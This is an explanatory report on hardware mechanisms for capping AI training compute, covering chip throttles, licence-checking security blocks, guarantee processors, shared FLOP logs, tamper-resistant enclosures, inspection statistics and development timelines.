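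Accel-Sim's predictions can be very inaccurate. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compared them with a real RTX A6000, a workstation card from the same generation as the A100. The error was at least 100% for 10 of 143 test programs and reached 543% in the worst case. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) scaled the older version of Accel-Sim to resemble an H100, which has important features that this version cannot model. For matrix multiplications from the same NVIDIA library that Ma and Forzani used, the simulator's cycle counts were off by an average of 46%.

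Such simulators are particularly weak at modelling the memory system, which all four controls act on. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) reduced the average error for an H100 from 37.7% to 21.3% by modelling the caches more accurately. For the A800, a version of the A100, the error fell only from 32.5% to 28.0%.

Errors of this size don't necessarily undermine the comparison between a normal and a throttled chip, because some of them affect both runs equally. The difference between 80% and 3% is also very large and has a clear physical explanation, so it would probably hold on a real chip. The exact percentages might change, and so might the ranking of controls with similar results. Ma and Forzani expect similar behaviour from newer GPUs, which still depend on caches and shared memory, but they did not simulate any.

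The study also covers only running finished models, not training them. Training multiplies large matrices with many tokens at a time, much as prompt reading does, so the same controls would probably slow it. But training also requires calculating how to adjust the model's parameters, and large runs exchange results between thousands of GPUs. Nobody has published figures for how these controls would affect training as a whole.

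A throttle that cut training to a fifth of its normal speed would lengthen the 29-day run from the earlier example to about 145 days. That is slightly longer than four and a half months, Parshall's current limit for a run worth starting. Ansari describes a much harsher proposal from the research organisation RAND, under which GPUs without a current licence would run at 1% of their normal performance. At that speed, the same run would take nearly eight years.

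None of the four controls counts operations, so the throttle cannot enforce a compute cap without a meter to tell it when to act.

### Triggering the throttle

Ma and Forzani treat the decision to throttle as a separate problem. An on-chip detector of bad behaviour could trigger the throttle and keep the whole process in hardware, but such a detector depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The trigger could instead be a command from a trusted authority, which the chip would have to verify cryptographically. Ma and Forzani expect verification to take most of the time between the command and the slowdown.

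Their assumption that no software can reach the controls is more plausible for the throttle itself than for an external command, which has to travel to the chip somehow.

The choice of trigger also determines how useful the fine levels of control would be. A detector that produced frequent false alarms would slow down honest users, though less severely than an off-switch. A human authority might respond too slowly for the microseconds saved in the circuits to matter. One candidate for that authority is the US Department of Homeland Security, which could order the throttling or shutdown of AI models that cost $100 million or more to train under a proposed bipartisan bill, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

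### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips that slow down one kind of work without slowing down others. In 2021, people were buying its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid computer owners for performing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. NVIDIA wanted more of the cards to go to gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect specific features of Ethereum mining and reduce mining speed by around 50%. At the same time, NVIDIA launched a separate line of processors for miners, with no display outputs.

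NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware, meant to prevent anyone from removing the limit, TechPowerUp reported. NVIDIA then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Earlier versions of these cards had gone on sale at full mining speed, so NVIDIA had its partners label the restricted versions "Lite Hash Rate", according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

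In May 2022, about fifteen months after the first restricted cards went on sale, the mining-software company NiceHash announced that it had fully removed the limit on some of them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that a half-speed throttle on AI work has also been removed from three generations of NVIDIA's consumer cards.

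NVIDIA's mining limit looked for signs of a particular algorithm and acted automatically, while the circuits in Ma and Forzani's Princeton design would restrict a resource only on command, whatever was running. NVIDIA's limit also relied partly on a driver and firmware, a dependence the Princeton design tries to avoid. The failure of the mining limit is therefore only indirect evidence about a throttle built entirely into the chip, but it is better evidence about owners' motives. Miners only wanted the full speed of hardware they had paid for, and the income from mining was enough to make someone develop and share a way round the limit.

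NVIDIA also left the cards it had already sold at full speed. Ma and Forzani's controls would likewise leave every accelerator made before their introduction unthrottled for as long as it worked, because a manufacturer can't add circuits to a finished chip.

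## Chips that count computation and require a licence

Several published designs add a meter that counts computation, which a throttle lacks, and in most of them the chip works only while it holds a current licence. Petrie (2025) gives the practical reason in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A chip that needs a regular "on" signal stops by itself when the signal ends, whereas nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

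### Petrie's compute allowance

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data, and keeps its own compute allowance:

- When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
- A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
- Each operation that the block permits lowers it by one.
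- At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

To get a licence, a block generates a random 128-bit number that it will use only once. The chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of treaty members. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature as the licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance.

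An old licence can't be reused, because the block's next number is different. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed every block's licence twice a day for five years, the chance of a new number matching any earlier one would be about 10^-25. The chip also holds no secret worth stealing, since the public key can check signatures but cannot create them.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Their share of the chip's area could differ, because designers pack some circuits more tightly than others. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into the layout may be harder than finding space for them. A faulty block could also stop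 a chip whose owner has a valid licence.

The allowance counts the actions of one circuit, which are not necessarily FLOP. Suppose a block controls a circuit that acts at most once per clock tick, on a chip with the A100's clock rate of 1.41 billion ticks a second. Twelve hours of continuous work would need an allowance of about 6.1 × 10^13, which fits in 46 bits. If the circuit is busy only half the time, the same licence lasts a day. Blocks that control different circuits would use up their allowances at different rates. Because one stopped circuit is enough to spoil a calculation, the owner would need a new licence when the busiest block ran out.

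Even a perfect count for each chip would not limit a training run. In the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and each contributes only 10^21. An accelerator that spends the same month running a chatbot could perform just as many operations. An authoriser that issued daily licences would have approved each chip 29 times by then. It could halt the run by refusing the next renewal, but only if it knew the chips were all training one model. Petrie suggests that later versions could tie a licence to particular model weights or approved workloads, which would require much more than a counter.

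### A second processor that supervises the chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to supply the missing information about the workload. It puts a smaller processor beside the accelerator to supervise it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) outlined a design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) developed it further for ARIA, a British government research agency.

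The supervising chip, or guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, and a sealed enclosure protects both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that one guarantee processor could supervise several accelerators in the same enclosure. Because instructions and data must pass through it, the processor can record the work, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and block an instruction that would break a rule. It could also sign a certificate stating that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The developer could show the certificate to a regulator without revealing the model's design or its training data.

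The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator because it can check that the accelerator did the work its operator declared by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should ideally keep up with one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell GPU, which has about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power.

Encryption is more demanding, and its cost depends on where the processor sits. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 simple operations for each byte, and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations that an H100 can perform each second:

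| Traffic to encrypt on an H100 | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and its main memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Between directly linked GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB | 3% |
| Between the GPU and the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne favour the cheapest position, on the network card, partly because another company could replace that card without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVIDIA's servers. But a network card doesn't carry the traffic between directly linked GPUs. It can read the accelerator's memory for more information, but Petrie and Aarne are not sure how far the guarantee processor could rely on those readings. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much performance an accelerator would lose if a second processor handled all its traffic. The estimates in the table cover only encryption.

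### Performance counters as meters

The cheapest option is to use the counters already on the chip. A 2024 RAND paper, which Ansari summarises, suggests adding logic that gives these counters a maximum value set by the licence. The H100's existing counters cover memory accesses and traffic between chips as well as FLOP, so a regulator could limit several quantities at once.

Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. Petrie's security blocks are a third possibility. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of them, whereas a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. But the blocks lie exposed across the whole chip, which makes them harder to enclose than a guarantee processor.

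These designs overlap more than that comparison implies, because the guarantee processor also needs a FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne list several possible sources for it, including the accelerator's own performance counters, the program code sent to the accelerator, and its power use. Power use would give a rough estimate at best, because Kimpson and colleagues measured a 25-fold range in energy per operation on an A100. A guarantee processor that relied only on the accelerator's counters would have the same weaknesses as those counters. Petrie and Aarne would therefore compare several sources, so that anyone falsifying the count would have to falsify all of them consistently.

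### One total for many chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof FLOP caps that halt a training run before it exceeds its authorised total. An international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, would set the thresholds and certify the hardware. The researchers acknowledge that a cap on each chip is not enough, because a developer could divide a large run into pieces that each stay below the cap. The chips need a way to keep a shared total.

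Petrie and colleagues proposed attaching a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording the computation that produced it. When chips combine their results, the receipts show how much computation went into the combined result, counting from the random numbers with which training began. A guarantee processor could refuse to combine results if the total would exceed the cap. Trusted organisations could receive licences for a higher cap.

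Adding up the receipts would count some operations more than once. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. B's receipt then shows a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it records 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so the error would soon make the total meaningless.

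Petrie and colleagues listed double counting as an open question in 2024. The following year, Petrie and Aarne proposed keeping a separate count for each chip:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | (empty) |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

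When a log arrives, the guarantee processor compares it with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip:

count(chip) = max(count in own log, count in received log)

The total is the sum of the separate counts, here 3,000. Each chip's work is counted only once, however often A and B exchange results.

Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 to identify the chip and 12 for its count, so a log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. If the log became a burden, intermediate devices could summarise the entries for groups of chips. Recording every operation would be far less practical because, by their estimate, the record would grow by a gigabyte every second in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

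The log tends to overstate the size of a run. It includes everything a chip has done since its last restart that could have influenced the result, so a chip that served customers for a week before joining a training run would add that week's computation to the count. The operator can reset the count only by switching the chip off long enough to clear its memory. The log can also miss some work, such as failed attempts to generate training examples on a chip that never sends anything afterwards.

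Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A half-trained model is a large file, and if it could enter a new run as ordinary data, its earlier training would not be counted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data and vouch that people produced it. Otherwise, the cluster could use the data only after a delay. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten successive runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months of waiting plus the training time. (Petrie and Aarne say at least 30 months.) Few developers would do this, since by then they could have trained a better model with newer methods.

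Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from combining several runs at the same time. That seems optimistic. The delay would badly disrupt ordinary training, but it would matter little to the spread-out method that Parshall describes, because its updates are occasional.

### Offline licensing

A chip can require a licence without counting FLOPs. RAND's offline licensing scheme, for example, slows unlicensed GPUs to 1% of their normal performance. The licence can arrive by any route, including on a storage device, so the scheme also works in data centres kept offline for security.

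Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version in which each licence contains a FLOP budget. They expect manufacturers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. A version built into the circuits would be more secure but take longer.

If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Daily renewals would shorten that delay, but they are a burden, and a network failure could stop a data centre. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way connections, which would let licences into a secure site without letting any data out. The licence could also state the oldest firmware version that the chip may run, which would force owners to install updates.

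One-way connections would not suit Petrie's security blocks, because each block must send out a new random number before it can receive a licence. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Both amounts are tiny, but the operator of an isolated data centre may object to any regular outgoing message that it cannot read.

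A licence measured in operations or clock cycles doesn't run down while the chip is idle, so an owner could leave chips unused and save their allowances for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports. A reliable clock on the chip would also solve the problem, since the licence could then expire on a fixed date.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold processors with a similar licence. Its On Demand programme, which began with the fourth generation of Xeon server processors, let customers pay to activate circuits that were already on the chip, such as accelerators for encryption and data analysis. Customers could buy a feature permanently or pay by use. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the processor stored a certificate and used it to authenticate the file that activated each feature.

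Many customers disliked paying extra for circuits they already owned, and Intel appears to have abandoned the programme. It archived the programme's public software repository on 10 November 2025, TechSpot reported. It also removed most of the documentation from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel does not seem to have announced this. Al Ramiah and colleagues had cited the programme as a precedent in September 2025, and Ansari's survey still called it commercially viable in April 2026, which looks out of date.

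On Demand shows that a manufacturer can build licence checks into ordinary server chips and sell them. It seems to have failed for commercial reasons, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had broken the licensing. But On Demand sold optional extras, so a customer who refused to pay still had a working processor. An accelerator that falls to 1% of its speed without a licence would be much harder to sell unless the law required every manufacturer to do the same.

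### Limits on fast connections

RAND's paper also proposes a "fixed set", which limits how many chips can work closely together. Accelerators in an approved group could exchange data at full speed, but their connections to chips outside it would be slow. Ansari reports that one version, which came out of a US government request for comment, would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. For comparison, NVLink on the H100 carries 900 gigabytes per second.

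A fixed set restricts a cluster's speed, so it limits total FLOP only indirectly. A group of 1,000 accelerators like those in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. It would get just under halfway in four and a half months, which is currently the longest run worth starting, according to Parshall. The rule would therefore keep most developers below the EU's threshold without counting operations, as long as the groups could not cooperate and nobody replaced the chips with faster ones.

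Newer training methods make such cooperation easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that spread large-scale training across distant chips, using about one-hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and produced comparable models. At that ratio, a connection of 1 gigabyte per second would be roughly as useful to a developer as 100 gigabytes per second is in conventional training. The higher figure is the full capacity of NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, a modern data-centre network card.

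Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so they don't prove that the same approach works at the frontier. But the trend is clearly bad for the fixed set. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using the fixed set only alongside a mechanism that tracks total compute. Ansari also finds no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing large scientific calculations.

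A limit on cluster size may remain as a fallback. Guarantee processors could enforce one by giving the keys to encrypted traffic only to approved chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanently approved version of the FlexHEG firmware that restricts only cluster size. Any owner could return to it if later rules became too intrusive. But because its approval would be permanent, nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

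### Signature algorithms fixed in silicon

All these designs depend on signatures that nobody can forge. In Petrie's main design, the public key and the circuit that checks signatures are permanent. This protects them from software and from configuration mistakes, but nobody can replace them after manufacture. Ansari notes the same weakness in security hardware generally. If an algorithm becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip.

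Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which engineers have tested extensively and fits into a small circuit. A powerful enough quantum computer could break it. Anyone who could forge its signatures could issue licences for every chip that relied on it, without opening any of them.

Cryptography in use today can also weaken for other reasons. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms, so it does not show whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA or any particular licensing design. It is still a good reason not to make a treaty depend on one algorithm for the lifetime of a chip.

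Petrie proposes giving each chip several kinds of security block that use different signature algorithms, some resistant to quantum computers. Each block controls something the chip needs, so if someone forged one kind of licence, the other blocks would still keep the chip locked. Honest owners would notice no difference, because the authoriser could continue to sign all the licences as before.

Some blocks could do without public keys. One variant uses AES-256, a standard encryption algorithm, with a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser. In another, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 that the block's random number selects. After about 100 licences, which Petrie expects to last five years with monthly renewal, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would typically have to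 guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. That leaves about 34 million possibilities, and if the block accepts only one attempt a second, trying them all would take more than a year. The allowance returns to zero at power-off, so a chip that restarts often would use up its secret faster.

Unlike the main design, both variants store a secret on the chip. Petrie argues that the different kinds of block have different weaknesses, and an attacker would have to overcome every kind.

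FlexHEG is easier to repair, because software on the guarantee processor does much of the checking and an approved update could add a new algorithm. But the processor must already have a way to verify the update's signature. Petrie and Aarne therefore want updates to use quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

### What engineers have built

Many of the components such a chip would need already exist. The H100 has performance counters, keys that NVIDIA stores permanently on each GPU during manufacture, and a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware. Intel has sold processors that check licences. Petrie and colleagues described work in 2024 on a FlexHEG proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that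 takes high-resolution power measurements.

The complete mechanisms exist only as proposals. They include Petrie's security blocks, a guarantee processor that handles an accelerator's traffic, the shared FLOP log, and a fixed set that the chips enforce themselves. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no working prototypes of on-chip meters or hardware off-switches, and considered chip-level limits on networking even less developed, rating them speculative.

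Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are now building. The research they recommend would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a working system. That is a modest effort for the chip industry. They think a version based on new firmware or add-on hardware could follow within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

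Building the mechanism into the accelerators themselves would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, chips without a meter would remain useful for the largest training runs until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

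## Protection against physical tampering

Engineers never designed thermal protection to withstand an owner who can disconnect a chip from every network, open its casing and work on it in a laboratory for months. An owner with 10,000 chips can ruin a few in the process and still have plenty left.

AI accelerators have other security features, but those on the H100 do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack, according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes. Researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities in commercial secure processors, and O'Gara and colleagues add that the laboratory tools for examining and altering chips are becoming cheaper and more widely available. The short working life of an accelerator, which they put at about three years, helps the defender somewhat, because attackers have to start again if each new generation fixes the known flaws.

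### Grades of protection

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues define the grades by what an attacker can afford. The stronger the protection, the less it needs from inspectors:

| Grade | What the protection does | What it needs from inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Does not prevent tampering, but leaves signs that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply | Regular access to a sample of chips |
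| Tamper-resistant | Makes tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers, but not all | Access to chips whose owners could afford to tamper |
| Tamper-proof | Makes tampering impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker | Little or nothing, if the protection really is that strong |

The same casing could be tamper-proof against a small company but only tamper-resistant against a government. CNAS thinks tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, and sees tamper-proofing as a later goal that would reduce the need for inspections.

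A chip can also react to tampering, for example by deleting its cryptographic keys or permanently disabling itself. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has already done, since an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust the chip's records. To guarantee how a chip will be used in the future, the chip must disable itself before its owner can bypass the rule. A compute cap meant to stop a training run, and not just record it, therefore needs a chip that can do this.

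### Firms, covert groups and states

Ansari divides potential attackers into three groups. One is commercial firms, which might want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. Ansari expects them to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle address. Petrie and Aarne expect a firm to involve only a few trusted employees because of the risk of whistleblowers, but they acknowledge that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

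A well-funded covert group could afford some physical attacks. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to withstand a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but only $10,000 per chip for 100,000.

A state has specialised semiconductor laboratories and could assign hundreds of experts to a secret effort, or thousands if it openly abandoned a treaty. The state might also take part in designing or manufacturing the chips. Ansari considers this involvement the more serious danger, because a weakness introduced at that stage could affect an entire production run before anyone had sealed a chip. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips.

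Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. CNAS distinguishes between those who spend little and are very averse to discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who do not care whether they are discovered. Tamper evidence can deter the first two groups, but a government that has announced its withdrawal from a treaty has no reason to hide its tampering.

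### The cost of defeating thousands of chips

Stealing an AI model may require access to only one chip that holds it. Exceeding a compute cap usually requires thousands of chips, so an attacker's costs depend on how much of the work has to be repeated:

total cost = cost of developing a method + (number of chips × cost per chip)

Suppose a method of unlocking chips costs $100 million to develop and $50,000 to apply to each chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips then costs $600 million. If applying it costs only $100 per chip, the total falls to $101 million, and unlocking 100,000 chips costs $9 million more. Designers should therefore try above all to raise the cost of unlocking each chip.

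Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. That seems reasonable as long as no shortcut works on all of them at once. A software flaw or a secret shared by many chips could provide such a shortcut, which is why Petrie wants any secret stored on a chip to be unique to that chip. The argument also lacks a figure for the cost of defeating each device's protection, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate for today's best enclosures.

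### One enclosure or thousands of checks

FlexHEG would seal the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor inside one enclosure, which would protect the keys, usage records and model weights as well as the cap. Sensors with a backup battery would detect a breach even when the main power was off. The enclosure would then erase the secrets inside and, if its designers chose, disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

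Companies already sell enclosures like this for small processors that handle cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices that had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. IBM and a company called Private Machines made them. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

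An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it produces so much heat, up to 1,200 watts in NVIDIA's B200. Any layer between the chip and its cooler adds thermal resistance. An extra 0.01 °C per watt would raise the 700-watt accelerator in the earlier example from 86 °C to 93 °C. To stay at 86 °C, it would have to throttle to about 620 watts. Designers could put the cooler inside the enclosure instead, but then the air, the coolant or the heat itself would have to cross the security boundary.

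Repairs are another problem, because nobody should be able to reopen a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, though many of these may not have needed a physical repair. An enclosure around a whole tray or rack would be quicker to develop than one around each chip, and could include spare accelerators to replace failed ones. But a single breach would expose many chips.

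False alarms are also a problem in large clusters. If each enclosure had one every 100 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 separately enclosed chips would have about 100 a year, or roughly two a week, and each could interrupt training or destroy an accelerator. By comparison, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of a US supercomputing centre that physically replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would replace 45 a year.

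Petrie's scattered security blocks let the owner cool and service the accelerator as usual. Attackers usually need to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the calculations the blocks control. But the blocks only determine whether the chip can work. They don't protect a model's weights, and in Petrie's main design they keep no record of what the chip has computed.

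Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough, because smartcards and payment terminals need a lot of extra circuitry to resist physical attacks. An H100 probably has room for it, since 10,000 blocks of twice that size would use only 1% of its transistors. The blocks could also make chips less reliable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would contain a faulty block and might stop working. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk as they do for a chip's other circuits.

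Nothing prevents a manufacturer from using both approaches, and Petrie lists enclosures as an extra layer of protection for the blocks.

### What inspection can add

Inspection can compensate for weaker hardware because a large training run needs so many chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips shows signs of tampering and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately

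1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% of the chips are altered, inspectors need to examine 44 for a 99% chance of finding one. If 1% are altered, they need to examine 459. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, they would need to examine 90 chips when 10% are altered. Altered chips may be difficult to recognise. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the complexity of modern chips helps to hide changes, though it also makes them harder to carry out. A damaged seal on an enclosure should be much easier to find.

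An owner could try to hide altered chips from inspectors by reporting them as lost or broken. But a 10,000-chip cluster might normally replace 45 chips in a year, and those 45 would need nearly 18 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. An owner who reported 1,000 missing would have to explain why the number was so far above normal.

Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but expensive, and video inspections as cheaper but easier to deceive. They also propose randomly asking owners to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The owner could use a loaned replacement in the meantime. These requests are mainly meant to confirm that the chip is still in the right country, but staff could also check it for tampering. They would suit individually enclosed chips much better than a sealed rack of 72.

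Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that equipment works, and suggest having a running chip prove its identity cryptographically.

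Inspectors must also know where the chips are, because they cannot check tamper-evident seals on chips they never find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They also cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

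Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, foreign inspectors might have less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security and rely more on technical verification there. These sites would therefore need the strongest hardware protection, but the governments that own them are also the best equipped to defeat it. If verification is inadequate, the draft treaty requires the chips to be off, with inspectors or another approved method continually confirming that they are. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

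### Detecting tampering or making it impossible

Ansari argues that cheating should be detectable, the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear material. Tampering should cost firms and covert groups more than compliance. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can later find.

The FlexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), demands much more. It requires that nobody be able to bypass the check and still have a working chip, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. The memo argues that this is necessary because penalties may come too late if a violation leads to a catastrophe, and because governments will keep racing unless each is confident that the others can't break the rules. It adds that such chips could remove the need for central chip registries and even human inspections, which some governments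 might find too intrusive.

The memo is right that evidence can come too late. The 10,000-chip training run in the earlier example takes 29 days, so inspectors who visited every three months might find broken seals two months after the developer had finished the model. To catch such a run in progress, they would have to visit at least monthly or have some other warning.

But the memo's standard is probably unattainable for now, given what Petrie and Aarne say about states and today's best enclosures. In a FlexHEG report that Ansari quotes, Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne argue that protection only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less attractive without perfect verification. This is a poor example, because the convention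 has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear safeguards are a better model, and they depend on frequent access by inspectors. A government that wants to avoid such access cannot yet rely on the hardware instead.

### Development time

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could make their hardware adequately secure with 18 months to four years of work. According to Ansari, the full study adds about four years for protected chips to become sufficiently widespread. If firms began at the start of 2027, the technology would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for built-in hardware gives almost the same latest date, but its earliest date is nearly two years sooner.

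Tamper evidence could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres within one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work. Owners could add this protection to chips they already have.

Progress on tamper protection has been slow. The FlexHEG memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still knew of no working ones. There has been more progress on verifying a chip's location from how quickly it replies to servers at known sites. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic version for the H100, and that NVIDIA is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Location verification could expose smuggling, but it would not reveal that an owner had altered a chip without moving it.

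Other researchers are trying to rely less on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of monitoring individual accelerators. Inspectors would have far fewer devices to protect, but they would also have to make sure that the data centre had no other connection.

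Commercial demand may fund some of the work on enclosures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect AI models from physical attacks on the hardware, which developers have reason to want because it would make their models harder to steal. But a developer who buys an enclosure to keep thieves out would normally control the keys, and enforcing a compute cap would require someone else to control them.

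## Laws, chipmakers and who would control the limits

No government appears to have required AI chips to slow down or stop on an outside authority's command. By December 2026, lawmakers and chipmakers had gone no further than tracking, which means checking that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. Tracking leaves the owner in full control of the chip, while a remote throttle or off-switch would give an authority some of that control. The main US bill on the subject originally included tracking and a plan to study stronger measures, but its sponsors have since dropped most of that plan.

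### The Chip Security Act

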